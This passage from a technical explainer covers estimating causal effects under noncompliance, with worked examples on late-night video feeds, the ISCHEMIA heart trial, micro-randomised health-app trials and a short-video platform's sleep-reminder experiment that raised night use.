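If the leak is small, an auditor can still bound the effect. In the habit example, the average loss is 0.20 per complier, and the auditor might assume that those who return on Tuesday lose between 0 and 2 points in total. If 5% of compliers return, the effect of one viewing on the other 95% then lies between −0.21 and −0.11. If half return, it lies between −0.40 and +1.60, which is too wide to be useful. An analyst who finds only a few unprompted viewers therefore need not abandon the method.

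Kédagni, Wu and Cui (2024), in *Robust Identification in Randomized Experiments with Noncompliance*, study more generally what an experiment can identify when the standard assumptions may fail. One of their approaches keeps random assignment and the exclusion restriction but drops monotonicity. That would suit a notification that provokes reactance, but not one that wakes people up, because the exclusion restriction rules out direct effects of the notification.

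The simplest way to handle direct effects of the notification is the sensitivity calculation from the first section, which shows how the LATE would change if the notification itself affected wellbeing. The auditor can get some idea of the size of this effect by randomising notifications among users who almost never follow them, then comparing the ratings of those who were and weren't notified. However, these users may be less bothered by notifications than other users are.

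Some econometric estimators do not require a figure for the direct effect. They use the fact that a nudge can change how much viewing *varies* between users as well as its average. Let D be hours of viewing, let *b* be the effect of an hour on the rating, and suppose *b* is the same for everyone. Within the nudged group everybody got the notification, so its direct effect cannot explain why users who watched more gave different ratings from users who watched less. The same is true of the control group, where nobody got it. Comparing the two groups gives

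b = (Cov[D, Y | Z = 1] − Cov[D, Y | Z = 0]) / (Var[D | Z = 1] − Var[D | Z = 0])

Suppose the variance of viewing is 1.5 in the nudged group and 1.0 in the control group, and its covariance with the rating is −0.45 and −0.35, respectively. Then *b* is −0.10 / 0.5 = −0.20 per hour. If the nudge adds 0.2 hours of viewing on average and lowers the average rating by 0.06, viewing accounts for 0.04 of the loss and the notification itself for 0.02. The usual ratio would be −0.06 / 0.2 = −0.30 per hour, because it counts the whole loss as an effect of viewing.

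This estimator assumes that hidden traits, such as loneliness, contribute the same amount to the covariance in both groups. A notification that mainly draws in lonely people violates that assumption. The problem is worst when only nudged users have access. Nobody in the control group watches, so its variance and covariance are zero, and the formula reduces to a comparison of viewers with non-viewers among nudged users. In the first section's example, this naive comparison gave −0.95 when the true effect was −0.20. The estimator therefore can't substitute for one-sided noncompliance. It also treats *b* as constant, which ignores the differences between users that led economists to define the LATE.

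If the auditor does not need the effect of watching, she can also report the intention-to-treat effect, which remains valid however many routes lead to the video. *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?* (Della Penna, 2026) gives a reason to regard this effect as more than a fallback. For systems that learn which recommendations to make, the paper distinguishes the value of a recommendation from the value of the treatment it recommends.

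In Della Penna's example, a clinician can see which of two treatments suits each patient, but the system cannot. Every patient gets the right treatment if the system leaves the choice to the clinician, but half would get the wrong one if it could impose one treatment on all of them. The value of a recommendation therefore depends partly on people's discretion to ignore or adapt it. Della Penna concludes that this value is the right thing to estimate if people will keep receiving recommendations, and that the effect of the treatment matters more to someone who wants to redesign the system or give advice that holds outside it.

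The effect of the treatment also matters more to a regulator who wants to know whether late-night viewing itself harms people. The intention-to-treat effect can be badly misleading here. If nearly everyone was going to stay up for the last episode of a series anyway, a notification about it will have an effect close to zero, even if watching the episode makes the whole audience lose a night's sleep.

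## Evidence from trials in which uptake changes over time

Medical researchers often run trials in which some people take up the treatment late or without being offered it. In one common design, researchers randomise people once and follow them for months or years, during which uptake increasingly differs from the assignment. Developers of health apps use another design, in which they randomise the same people again each time the treatment could be offered. An auditor could use either design, but the two suit different questions and require different assumptions.

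### One lottery, many starting dates

Suppose the video app adds a late-night feed that stays on once a user switches it on in their settings. At the start of week 1, the app invites a random half of its users to switch it on. The setting is open to everyone, so some uninvited users find it later. All users rate their wellbeing at the end of each week.

A common way to analyse such data is to treat each week as a separate experiment and divide that week's difference in average ratings between the two groups by that week's difference in the share of users who have the feed. Ferman and Tecchio (2025), in *Dynamic LATEs with a Static Instrument*, show that this gives the ordinary LATE in the first week, but that later estimates can be badly wrong because they mix people who have had the feed for different lengths of time and can give some of them negative weight.

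For example, suppose 40% of users switch the feed on in week 1 if invited, and nobody does so that week without an invitation. Half of these compliers, or 20% of all users, are *late starters*, who would find the setting and switch it on in week 2 if not invited. The other half switch it on only if invited, and the remaining 60% of users never do. The feed lowers a user's rating by 0.50 in her first week of use, when it disrupts her sleep, and by 0.10 in her second, when she has partly adjusted.

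| | Invited | Not invited | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: users with the feed | 40% | 0% | 40 points |
| Week 1: effect of the feed on the average rating | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Week 2: users with the feed | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Week 2: effect of the feed on the average rating | −0.04 | −0.10 | +0.06 |

The week 1 estimate is −0.20 / 0.40 = −0.50, which is correct. The week 2 estimate is +0.06 / 0.20 = +0.30, which makes the feed look beneficial even though in both weeks it harms everyone who has it.

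The reason is that the uninvited group contains people in their worst week. In week 2, the difference in average ratings is

0.40 × (−0.10) − 0.20 × (−0.50) = +0.06

Dividing by 0.20 gives the second-week effect a weight of 2 and the late starters' first-week effect a weight of −1. The weights add up to one, as in an ordinary average, but a harm with a negative weight counts as a benefit.

Ferman and Tecchio's full formula for two periods includes two more groups, both of whom ignore the invitation at first. The effect on people who start in week 2 only if they were invited gets a positive weight, and the effect on people who start in week 2 only if they were not invited gets a negative weight. The second group, called defiers, could arise in a training programme that bars people who turned down a place from applying again. Ruling out defiers does not solve the problem, because the late starters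 in the example are not defiers.

An auditor can sometimes detect negative weights from the uptake figures. If the gap in uptake between the two groups narrows from one period to the next, as it does here from 40 points to 20, some weights must be negative. A steady or widening gap does not guarantee that they are all positive.

The sign is most likely to flip when effects fade quickly. Ferman and Tecchio give the example of having a child, which probably reduces a parent's paid work most while the child is small. Some economists have used the success of fertility treatment as an instrument for having children. Several years later, many of the women whose first treatment failed have had a baby, and their children are younger than those of the women whose first treatment succeeded.

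### Recovering the effect of longer exposure

The analyst could divide week 2's difference in ratings by week 1's gap in uptake, which gives +0.06 / 0.40 = +0.15. This is the effect of switching the feed on in week 1 compared with whatever the compliers would have done otherwise. Half of them would have stayed without the feed, so they are 0.10 worse off. The other half would have been in their first week with it, so they are 0.40 better off because they have already been through that week. An auditor checking whether the feed is harmful could easily misread the result.

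To get the effect of a second week with the feed compared with never having had it, the analyst has to add back the harm to the late starters. Ferman and Tecchio do this by assuming that a first week with the feed has the same average effect on late starters in week 2 as it had on compliers in week 1. If RF is the difference in ratings and FS the gap in uptake, the second-week effect is then

RF₂ / FS₁ + [(FS₁ − FS₂) / FS₁] × (RF₁ / FS₁) = 0.15 + 0.5 × (−0.50) = −0.10

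which is correct. With more weeks, the analyst repeats the correction, using the effects already estimated to correct the next one.

She can also drop the assumption and report a range. If she claims only that late starters lose between 0 and 1 point on average in their first week, the second-week effect lies between −0.35 and +0.15. She could conclude that this effect is harmful only if she believed that late starters lose more than 0.30 points on average.

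### The ISCHEMIA heart trial

*Instrumental Variables with Time-Varying Exposure* (Angrist, Ferman and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to ISCHEMIA, a trial of 5,179 patients whose hearts were getting too little blood. Researchers randomly assigned each patient to an invasive or a conservative strategy. Under the invasive strategy, patients were to receive drugs and, if feasible, a procedure to restore blood flow, such as bypass surgery. Under the conservative strategy, they were to receive drugs first and have the procedure only if the drugs did not help enough. The trial lasted up to five years.

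Many patients in both arms did not follow their assigned treatment. After one year, 80% of the invasive group and 12% of the conservative group had had a procedure, and after five years, 83% and 29% had. The gap narrowed every year, so separate yearly estimates of the effect of having had a procedure would have included negative weights.

Patients reported their symptoms and quality of life on a questionnaire. Its summary score averaged 86 to 89, with a standard deviation of about 15. The table shows the effect on that score. The intention-to-treat estimates compare the two arms in each year of the trial. The "as-treated" estimates compare patients by the treatment they actually had, ignoring the randomisation. The instrumental-variable estimates, with standard errors in brackets, give the effect of having had the procedure for a given number of years, compared with never having had it.

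| Year | Had a procedure, conservative arm | Had a procedure, invasive arm | Intention-to-treat | As-treated | Instrumental variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 80% | 3.23 | 1.96 | 4.68 (0.67) |
| 2 | 17% | 81% | 1.85 | 1.94 | 3.05 (0.70) |
| 3 | 19% | 81% | 2.57 | 1.96 | 4.11 (0.88) |
| 4 | 24% | 82% | 1.76 | 2.42 | 3.24 (1.20) |
| 5 | 29% | 83% | 2.00 | 1.52 | 3.77 (1.69) |

Angrist and colleagues conclude that the procedure improves compliers' summary scores by about four points and that the improvement lasts, whereas earlier analyses of the trial reported modest benefits that faded. The gain on a separate score for chest-pain frequency was 5.3 points after one year and between 2.5 and 3.1 points after that. The later estimates are imprecise because the number of patients in the analysis falls from about 4,300 in the first year to 670 in the fifth. Most of this drop occurs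 because the trial ended before later recruits had been in it that long. The 95% interval for the improvement in the summary score after five years runs from about 0.5 to 7.1 points.

The as-treated estimates are lower because sicker patients were more likely to have the procedure whatever their assignment. These always-takers had an average summary score of 64 at the start of the trial, compared with 74.5 for compliers. The compliers' average was almost identical to the whole sample's, 74.3, so the usual objection that compliers are unrepresentative is weak in this trial.

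The estimates depend on an assumption that Angrist and colleagues call *wave ignorability*. The effect of the procedure may change in any way with the time since a patient had it, but on average it must not depend on the year of the trial. For example, the average benefit in the first year after surgery must be the same in year 1 of the trial as in year 4. Adding up the yearly effects into the totals in the table requires a stronger version, in which these effects are also the same across groups of compliers, even if assignment changed the groups' exposure by different amounts.

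They tested how much this matters by letting effects deviate from the assumption by a given fraction of their estimated size. With deviations of up to a quarter, they could still rule out a zero effect for both scores in every year except the fifth. With deviations of up to a half, they could rule it out only for the summary score in the first three years. The test also assumes that compliers assigned to the invasive strategy would have the procedure straight away or not at all, which fits the trial's records well. Under the same assumption, more than 80% of compliers would have had no procedure by each follow-up if assigned to drugs. Late starters were therefore a small minority of compliers in ISCHEMIA, whereas they are half of the compliers in the feed example.

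### A feed that keeps changing

Wave ignorability is plausible for heart surgery, because an operation in the fourth year of a trial is much like one in the first. It is much less plausible for a feed, because the platform may change its ranking model or add autoplay, and users may be sitting exams one month and on holiday the next. Ferman and Tecchio have a similar concern about job training, since its effect on employment probably depends on whether the economy is in recession.

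The assumption allows the feed's effect to depend on how long a user has had it, so the method still works if the feed becomes more compelling as it adapts to her tastes. But a ranking model is also trained on data from other users. A user who joins in week 2 may get a feed already tuned on everyone who joined in week 1, so its effect in her first week may differ from its effect in theirs, which the assumption does not allow.

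Suppose an update makes the feed harder for newcomers to stop using, so that late starters lose 0.80 in their first week instead of 0.50, while people in their second week still lose 0.10. The difference in ratings in week 2 becomes −0.04 + 0.16 = +0.12. The corrected estimate is 0.12 / 0.40 + 0.5 × (−0.50) = +0.05, so the harmful feed still appears slightly beneficial after the correction.

Both papers also assume that treatment is irreversible, as a bypass is, but people switch feeds off. An auditor could define uptake as having *ever* switched the feed on, just as Ferman and Tecchio suggest defining treatment as a pupil's first enrolment in a charter school. The effect then includes whatever follows, such as switching the feed off after a bad week.

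The platform could freeze the ranking model for everyone in the experiment, but it would then be testing a product that its other users no longer have. Ferman and Tecchio propose a second lottery instead. If the app invites a random half of the remaining users in week 2, it can measure how a first week with the updated feed affects the people who accept. If that effect is −0.80, the correction gives 0.30 + 0.5 × (−0.80) = −0.10, which is again correct. The auditor no longer has to assume that the feed stayed the same, but she still has to assume that late starters react to it like the people who accepted the second invitation.

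### Drink Less and the effect of sending

The second design is the micro-randomised trial, introduced earlier. Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* that a single participant may be randomised at hundreds or even thousands of decision points. Developers use these trials to find out when a notification is worth sending. Notifications interrupt people, and those who get too many may stop noticing them or abandon the app. Designers can also exclude some moments in advance, such as when a participant is driving.

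Drink Less is an app for people in the United Kingdom who want to cut down on alcohol. It used to send a notification at 11 a.m. asking users to complete their mood and drinking diaries. In *Notifications to Improve Engagement With an Alcohol Reduction App*, Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2020) planned a trial that moved this notification to the evening, when users may be more at risk of drinking too much and have more opportunity to open the app. Participants were adults whose answers to a standard questionnaire indicated risky drinking. At 8 p.m. on each of 30 days, the app randomly sent each participant nothing (40% probability), the standard message (30%) or one of 30 new messages (30%).

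The main report on the trial, *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* (2023), measured whether the user opened the app in the next hour. *Incorporating nonparametric methods for estimating causal excursion effects in mobile health* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the data from 349 participants, counting how many screens each user viewed between 8 and 9 p.m. They found that notifications significantly increased screen views. The estimated effect was larger for the standard message than for the new ones, although the researchers had written the new messages to increase users' motivation. In two of the three estimation methods, the effect also weakened the longer people had the app. It did not vary significantly with how much someone had used the app the day before.

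These results are excursion effects, like those described earlier. Liu and colleagues compare two cases, in which the app follows its random schedule up to evening t and then either certainly sends a notification or certainly does not:

log ( E[Yₜ(Z₁, …, Zₜ₋₁, 1)] / E[Yₜ(Z₁, …, Zₜ₋₁, 0)] )

Yₜ is the number of screens viewed in the hour after 8 p.m., and each Z is one evening's nudge. The effect is a ratio instead of a difference because users viewed no screens on most evenings. For example, if users average 1.2 screens on evenings with a notification and 0.4 on evenings without one, the ratio is 3.

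The formula does not include D, the user's uptake, so estimating an excursion effect, like estimating the intention-to-treat effect of a single nudge, does not require an exclusion restriction, monotonicity or one-sided noncompliance. Anyone can open Drink Less without a reminder, which would be a serious problem for the methods in the earlier sections, but it is not a problem for estimating an excursion effect.

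The outcomes in Drink Less, opening the app and viewing its screens, are what we call uptake. The trial shows that notifications get people to open the app, and this effect corresponds to the denominator of the LATE. It does not show whether using the app that evening led anyone to drink less.

An excursion effect also depends on the trial's notification schedule. Participants in Drink Less got a notification on 60% of evenings, and the estimate averages over the effects of those earlier notifications. A platform that notifies users every evening may tire them out, so the same message could have a smaller effect there.

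### Effects that appear weeks later

Screen views in the next hour are a *proximal* outcome, meaning one that follows soon after the nudge. Wellbeing needs a *distal* outcome, because lost sleep or a growing habit may take weeks to do damage. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, extends the method to an outcome that researchers measure once, at the end of the trial:

τ(t) = E[Y(nudge at t, usual schedule otherwise) − Y(no nudge at t, usual schedule otherwise)]

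If the app flips a fair coin for every user each evening, the simplest estimate of τ(5) is the average final rating of users who got a notification on the fifth evening, minus the average of those who did not. Notifications on all other evenings remain random in both groups. If the probabilities vary with a user's history, the analyst needs weights like those in the two-evening example. Qian's estimator also uses a model to predict the final outcome, which reduces the noise. Because the analyst knows the nudge probabilities, a wrong model does not bias the result in a large trial.

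The estimate, like the effect of being drawn in once, includes everything that follows, such as extra viewing on later evenings and any further notifications that result. The analyst doesn't have to know which of these happened.

Averaging over evenings greatly reduces the number of users needed to detect an effect of a given size. The single-notification experiment needed about 78,000 answers in total to detect a change of 0.04 in average wellbeing. With 30 independent coin flips per user, every final rating contributes to 30 comparisons, so roughly 2,600 users would be enough to detect an average effect of the same size. But one notification probably changes a rating several weeks later by much less than 0.04, and detecting an effect a tenth as large would require about 260,000 users.

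Qian applied the method to HeartSteps, a six-week trial that encouraged 37 inactive adults to move more. Five times a day, each eligible participant had a 60% chance of getting a suggestion from the app to walk or stretch. The distal outcome was average daily steps in the sixth week, a sign of whether people had formed a habit. On average, one suggestion in the first five weeks raised this outcome by an estimated 69 steps (95% interval −107 to 245). In a model that let the effect change steadily over time, the first suggestion raised it by an estimated 344 steps (−74 to 761), and the effect fell by 3.4 steps with each later decision point (−7.5 to 0.7).

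Qian concludes that early suggestions may do more for long-term habits than later ones, but all three intervals include zero, so the trial is also consistent with suggestions having no lasting effect at any point. HeartSteps had only 37 people, so it is mainly useful as an example of how to do the calculation.

The distal effect depends on the schedule just as the proximal one does. Suppose each evening's reminder to take a walk raises a user's rating at the end of the month by 0.10, but every pair of reminders on consecutive evenings annoys her and lowers it by 0.06. An additional reminder in the middle of the month then has an effect of

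0.10 − 2 × 0.06 × p

where p is the probability of a reminder on each of the neighbouring evenings. The effect is +0.076 if the app sends reminders on 20% of evenings, +0.028 at 60% and −0.008 at 90%. The same message is helpful on a sparse schedule and slightly harmful on a dense one.

An auditor also can't add up these effects to judge the whole schedule. At 60%, the effects of the 30 reminders sum to 0.91, but sending all 30 instead of none would raise the rating by 1.26. Measuring the effect of stopping notifications altogether requires a group that gets none.

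### From sending to using, with repeated lotteries

Some recent work tries to derive the effect of uptake from the effect of sending when people can act without a nudge. Picchetti (2026), in *Finite Population Inference for Factorial Designs and Panel Experiments with Imperfect Compliance*, studies experiments that randomise people again in every period, with a method that allows for always-takers. For the video app, the method identifies the effects of watching on both evenings, on Monday only and on Tuesday only, each compared with watching on neither. All three effects are for people who are compliers on both evenings, whereas each when-to-treat effect in the earlier section was for a different group of compliers.

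The calculation compares all four nudge sequences. Suppose these are the shares of users who watch on both evenings:

| Nudges | Watch on both evenings |
|---|---|
| Both evenings | 20% |
| Monday only | 8% |
| Tuesday only | 6% |
| None | 4% |

The 4% who watch twice without any nudge are always-takers on both evenings. Another 4% watch twice after a nudge on Monday alone, so they are compliers on Monday and always-takers on Tuesday. By the same logic, 2% are always-takers on Monday and compliers on Tuesday. That leaves 20% − 4% − 4% − 2% = 10% who watch on both evenings only if nudged on both. In terms of the share who watch twice under each nudge schedule, this is 20 − 8 − 6 + 4 = 10. The same sum with ratings, counting anyone who didn't watch twice as zero, can be used to find these users' average rating after watching twice. Repeating the calculation for people who watch on neither evening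 gives the same users' average rating without any videos. The difference between the two averages is the effect of watching on both evenings.

This would answer the question about repeated use that one-sided noncompliance alone could not. The platform can even base each evening's nudge probabilities on what the user did before. But Picchetti assumes monotonicity, the exclusion restriction and no interference, and also that uptake in each period depends only on that period's nudge. Monday's notification must not make anyone more or less likely to watch on Tuesday, whether through habit, boredom or irritation. Miquel makes a similar assumption about the second evening.

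An auditor can test part of Picchetti's assumption. In the two-evening example, 25% of users watched on Tuesday if the app nudged them on Tuesday alone, but only 22% if it nudged them on both evenings. Under the assumption, the two shares would be equal, so a large enough experiment would reject it. Drink Less also gives reason to doubt the assumption, because the effect of its notifications seems to have worn off over the month. Some of that decline may be due to waning interest in the app, but if earlier notifications contributed to it, the assumption fails.

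The method works well in Picchetti's simulations, which satisfy the assumption. With 1,000 people, two periods and a true effect of 1 from second-period uptake, its average error was 0.03, and 95% of its confidence intervals contained the true effect. A conventional instrumental-variable estimate for the second period alone was too high by 0.37 on average, and only 61% of its intervals contained the true effect.

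Shea and Stocker's preliminary draft, *Dynamic Treatment Effects and Dynamic Selection with Time-Varying Instruments* (2026), lets people's responses depend on all the nudges they have had so far and allows for nudges that put some people off. But its method requires uptake to be irreversible, so it suits switching on the late-night feed better than watching a video each evening.

Analysts can classify people by when they would start under each possible sequence of nudges. With two periods there are up to 81 such types, and with three there are up to 65,536, so analysts need a theory of behaviour that rules out most of them. One such theory is that, without nudges, each person would start on a particular date or never, and that she starts earlier if she has had enough nudges. If nudges never put anyone off, this leaves six types for two periods. The theory can be tested because it assumes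 that only the number of nudges matters, so among people nudged once, the share who never start must be the same whether the nudge came in the first period or the second.

Once the analyst knows how common each type is, she can estimate effects in one of two ways. She can let the effect of the feed differ between types if she assumes that it depends on the time since a person started and not on the date. Or she can let it depend on when people started if she assumes that it is the same on average for every type, so that the feed harms those who join at the first invitation as much as those who hold out. Shea and Stocker are still working on a version that allows both, so for now an auditor has to make one of these assumptions.

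## A live recommender experiment in which a sleep reminder raised night use

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a trial inside a feed that learns from its users, unlike the trials discussed so far. A large Chinese short-video platform put reminders to go to sleep into people's feeds in the early hours of the morning, and night use of the app went up.

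### The campaign

The platform has over 400 million daily users, who spend about 1.8 hours a day on it. A typical user is shown about 400 full-screen videos a day, one at a time, and watches roughly 120 of them for at least five seconds. For the campaign, 28 celebrities, mostly actors and singers, recorded short clips telling viewers, as if talking to a friend, that it was late and time to sleep.

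The recommender scores each candidate video for each user and sends the 10 to 20 with the highest scores to her phone. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform added a bonus, b, to the scores of the reminders for a random 10% of its registered users:

score = f(user, video, context) + b × 1{boosted user, 1 to 5 a.m., no reminder so far}

The last term equals b when all the conditions in braces hold, and 0 otherwise. The bonus made a reminder more likely, but not certain, to reach the feed, where it displaced another video. The bonus switched off once a user had received a reminder, so nobody got more than one because of it. Other users could still get a reminder if its ordinary score was high enough.

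Luo and colleagues analysed 200,000 users, half with the boost and half without, all of whom had used the app on the first day of the campaign. Z is assignment to the boost, and D is 1 if at least one reminder appeared in the user's feed. Y is the user's time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m., in standard deviations.

### From the boost to the reminder to night use

| | Boost | No boost | Difference |
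|---|---|---|---|
| Got a reminder | 18.48% | 2.26% | 16.22 points |
| Average night use (standard deviations) | 0.4467 | 0.3893 | 0.0574 |

The intention-to-treat effect of the boost was a 14.75% increase in night use (0.0574 / 0.3893). Dividing 0.0574 by 0.1622 gives a LATE of 0.354 standard deviations, which Luo and colleagues report as a 92.85% increase among compliers. Total time on the app rose by 2.18%, so the extra night use did not simply replace use at other times. Time spent on live streams, which the boosted feed does not rank, did not change.

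Noncompliance was two-sided, as it usually is for recommendations, because 2.26% of users without the boost also got a reminder. Here the platform recorded those reminders directly. About 12% of the boosted users who got a reminder would have got one anyway.

The 68,520 users who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign provide a check, because the boost could not reach them. Similar shares of those with the boost (1.87%) and without it (1.78%) got a reminder, all outside those hours, and the two groups showed no visible difference in app use.

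The daily figures are less precise than their standard errors suggest, because the calculation uses 1.6 million user-days without allowing for similarity between one person's days. The estimated effect on night use is 36 times its standard error in the daily analysis and 15 times in a separate analysis with one observation per user per week. Even the lower ratio leaves no serious doubt that night use rose.

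The weekly analysis also shows how long the effects lasted:

| Week | Night use, everyone assigned | Night use, reported complier figure | Total use, everyone assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (campaign) | +13.82% | +86.88% | +2.07% |
| 1 | +6.93% | +43.14% | +0.86% |
| 2 | +6.14% | +38.20% | +0.80% |
| 3 | +6.02% | +37.42% | +0.97% |
| 4 | +4.95% | +30.73% | +0.94% |
| 5 | +4.41% | +27.35% | +0.94% |
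| 6 | +4.80% | +29.77% | +0.85% |
| 7 | +4.15% | +25.71% | +0.65% |
| 8 | +3.60% | +22.33% | +0.38% |

Two months after the boost ended, the people who had been eligible for it were still using the app more at night. The evidence for a lasting rise in total use is much weaker. The estimates for weeks 1 to 6 are about two standard errors from zero, and the last two estimates could easily be due to chance. Each complier figure is the effect of eligibility divided by the gap in exposure during the campaign, which avoids the negative weights described in the previous section. It measures the effect of getting a reminder during the campaign, including whatever followed from it.

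These effects are large for such a small change. Luo and colleagues note that the boost altered at most one in 400 of a user's daily recommendations. Since nobody got more than one boosted reminder in eight days, the share over the whole campaign is closer to one in 3,200.

### Nearly double, compared with what?

An increase of 92.85% sounds as if the reminder nearly doubled compliers' night use. The experiment does not show that, because the percentage divides the effect on compliers by an average for everybody. The denominator is 0.3813, the constant in the instrumental-variable regression. It equals the control group's average minus the part that the regression attributes to reminders:

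0.3893 − 0.0226 × 0.354 = 0.3813

About a third of the users in that average never opened the app at night, but every complier did. The boost does nothing until a user is on the app after 1 a.m., so anyone who got a reminder because of it would have been on the app at that hour anyway. Without the users who never opened the app at night, average night use in the control group is about 0.3893 / 0.657 = 0.59, and an effect of 0.354 is an increase of 60%.

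Compliers' own baseline is probably higher still. Only about 27% of boosted users who opened the app at night got a reminder, and someone who scrolls for two hours has more chances to get one than someone who checks the app for a minute.

The platform could calculate the baseline exactly. Kline and Walters (2017), in *On Heckits, LATE, and Numerical Equivalence*, give the standard formula for compliers' average untreated outcome when noncompliance is two-sided. With P₁ and P₀ for the shares who got a reminder with and without the boost, it is

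E[Y(0) | complier] = [(1 − P₀) × A − (1 − P₁) × B] / (P₁ − P₀)

A is average night use among control users who got no reminder (compliers and never-takers), and B is the average among boosted users who got none (never-takers only). As in the first section, the subtraction leaves only the compliers. For this experiment, the formula becomes

(0.9774 × A − 0.8152 × B) / 0.1622

Luo and colleagues do not report A or B. If A were 0.38 and B were 0.30, compliers would average 0.78 without a reminder, and the reminder would have raised their night use by 45%.

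Without A and B, we can still find a lower bound on the percentage increase. Compliers' baseline would be highest if they did all of the control group's night viewing, which would give them an average of 0.3893 / 0.1622 = 2.40. The increase would then be 14.75%, the same as the intention-to-treat effect. So if compliers use the app at night at least as much as other night users do, the reminder raised their night use by between 15% and 60%. The 0.354 doesn't depend on their baseline, so it is the safer number to quote.

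### Getting a reminder is not obeying it

A "complier" here is someone who got a reminder because of the boost, even if she dismissed it and stayed on her phone all night. The word is awkward for a sleep campaign because it suggests someone who put her phone down. Whether people did that shows up only in the outcome, as less night use.

Defining uptake this way makes the usual assumptions easier to defend than they are for a notification. A notification can annoy someone who ignores it, but a user cannot notice a changed score if no reminder reaches her feed. Defiers should also be very rare, because until a user has received a reminder, the bonus can only move one up the ranking.

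The exclusion restriction could fail for always-takers, because the boost may change when they get a reminder. Someone who would have seen the clip at noon might see it at 2 a.m. instead. If the change in timing raised always-takers' night use by as much as a reminder raised compliers', it would account for 0.0226 × 0.354 = 0.008 of the 0.0574, and the true LATE would be 0.305 instead of 0.354. The correction is modest because there are few always-takers.

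### How a reminder could teach the feed

Luo and colleagues propose that the reminder raised night use because the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content, and the campaign led it to correct this. A recommender estimates a user's tastes from her reactions to what it shows her. If it wrongly estimates that she has little interest in celebrities, it rarely shows her any, and so it rarely gets the data that would correct the estimate. The campaign's boost forced it to show her a celebrity clip. When she lingered on the clip, the recommender used this new data to offer her more celebrity clips and similar content.

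Their model puts this in symbols. Let θ be the share of celebrity content that would suit the user best, and m₀ the share that the recommender currently gives her. The quality of the match is 1 − (θ − m₀)², and she watches more when it is higher. New data move the recommender's estimate part of the way to the truth, on average to

m = (1 − ω) × m₀ + ω × θ

where ω is larger when the data are more informative. Retraining has costs, so the feed changes only if the new estimate differs from the old one by more than some threshold.

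Suppose θ is 0.9, m₀ is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.1. Ordinary use gives an ω of 0.2, so the estimate moves to 0.58 and the feed stays the same. The campaign gives an ω of 0.6, which moves the estimate to 0.74 and changes the feed. The match improves from 0.84 to 0.97. The new estimate persists after the campaign ends, so the user keeps watching more.

The recommender's later choices differed between the groups, as expected if it had learned something. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, games made up a 3.9% larger share of boosted users' feeds than of control users' feeds, astrology a 3.0% larger share and anime a 2.5% larger share. The share for books was 2.4% smaller and the share for cars 1.8% smaller. The absolute shifts were small, with games going from 3.92% of the feed to about 4.07%. Across the 38 categories, those that had tended to appear alongside celebrity content before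 the campaign gained the most.

Other details fit less well. If the recommender had underestimated people's taste for celebrities, celebrity entertainment should have gained the most after the campaign, but it gained 0.6% and came eighth. Music lost 1.0%, though eleven of the 28 celebrities were singers. Luo and colleagues also expected the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, since the recommender's predictions for them would be least certain. The estimated changes were largest in that group, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

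### Advertising, habit and later nights

The reminders might instead have worked as advertisements. A friendly half-minute video of a famous actor could make a viewer want more celebrity videos, or like the app more, without the recommender correcting any earlier mistake.

To test this, Luo and colleagues split viewing in each category into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommendations played

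The recommender controls how many videos it recommends, and the user decides what share of them to play. With an advertisement for celebrities, the share played rose in almost every category, although it should have risen mainly in categories close to celebrity content. The rise had no clear relationship to how close the category was (p = 0.23). The paper interprets this as a sign that the recommender also got better at choosing videos within each category.

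That is reasonable evidence against the idea that the reminder worked as an advertisement for celebrity content in particular. It is weaker evidence against the idea that it advertised the app as a whole, which could make people more willing to watch whatever came up. The authors accept that they cannot fully rule this out, but note that if people had grown fonder of the platform, they should also have watched more live streams, which they did not.

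Habit is another possible explanation. The payments experiment by Allcott and colleagues showed that app use can be habit-forming, and here the effect on night use fell from 13.8% to 3.6% over eight weeks, much as it would if a habit were wearing off. The authors object that a habit would repeat people's old viewing patterns instead of reshaping the feed. However, the platform's scores depend partly on the time of day. If people watch more games and anime at 2 a.m. than at noon, staying up later would change their mix of videos even if the recommender's estimate of their tastes stayed the same. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour of the night would help settle the question.

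The experiment leaves little doubt that the boost raised night use. It is plausible that the recommender's learning was the main reason, and there is some support for this, but the evidence is weaker because nobody randomised whether the recommender learned.

### The user's reaction and the system's

If the recommender did respond, the LATE of 0.354 is not simply the effect of a video on a person. Write M₁ for the state of the recommender after it has learned from a user's response to the reminder, and M₀ for the state it would otherwise have been in. Then

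LATE = E[Y(1, M₀) − Y(0, M₀) | complier] + E[Y(1, M₁) − Y(1, M₀) | complier]

The first term is the user's own reaction to the reminder, with the recommender held fixed. The second is what the recommender's learning adds.

The experiment identifies only the sum of the reminder's direct effect and the effect of the improved feed. The reminder may have sent people to bed a little earlier (−0.10) while the improved feed more than offset this (+0.454), or the celebrities themselves may have kept people watching (+0.30) while the feed added only +0.054. There is faint evidence for the first possibility. Among users who had not opened the app at night in the week before the campaign, those with the boost had about 2.4% less night use during it than those without. This estimate is only marginally significant, but it is what one would expect if the reminder worked as intended on people who rarely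 stayed up.

A platform could separate the two terms by keeping responses to the reminders out of the recommender's training data for a random half of the users in each group. If the boost *lowered* night use by 0.016 in that half, the users' own reaction would be −0.016 / 0.1622 = −0.10, and the rest of the original effect would be due to the recommender learning from those responses.

To measure what the campaign did to people, an auditor needs the combined effect of the users' own response and the recommender's, because both affect users. Fixing the campaign requires separate estimates of the two. If the celebrities in the reminders raised night use, the platform should make duller reminders, but if the recommender's training on the reminders raised it, the platform could keep them and stop training on them.

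The sum is also specific to this recommender in 2022. Another platform could show the same clips to similar people and get a different result because its system learns more slowly or had already learned its users' preferences.

### When the control group's feed learns too

A recommender can use what it learns from one user to choose recommendations for others, which breaks the assumption of no interference. According to Luo and colleagues, boosted users' responses help train parts of the model that are used for everyone, and videos that boosted users watch a lot may gain higher scores and so reach control users.

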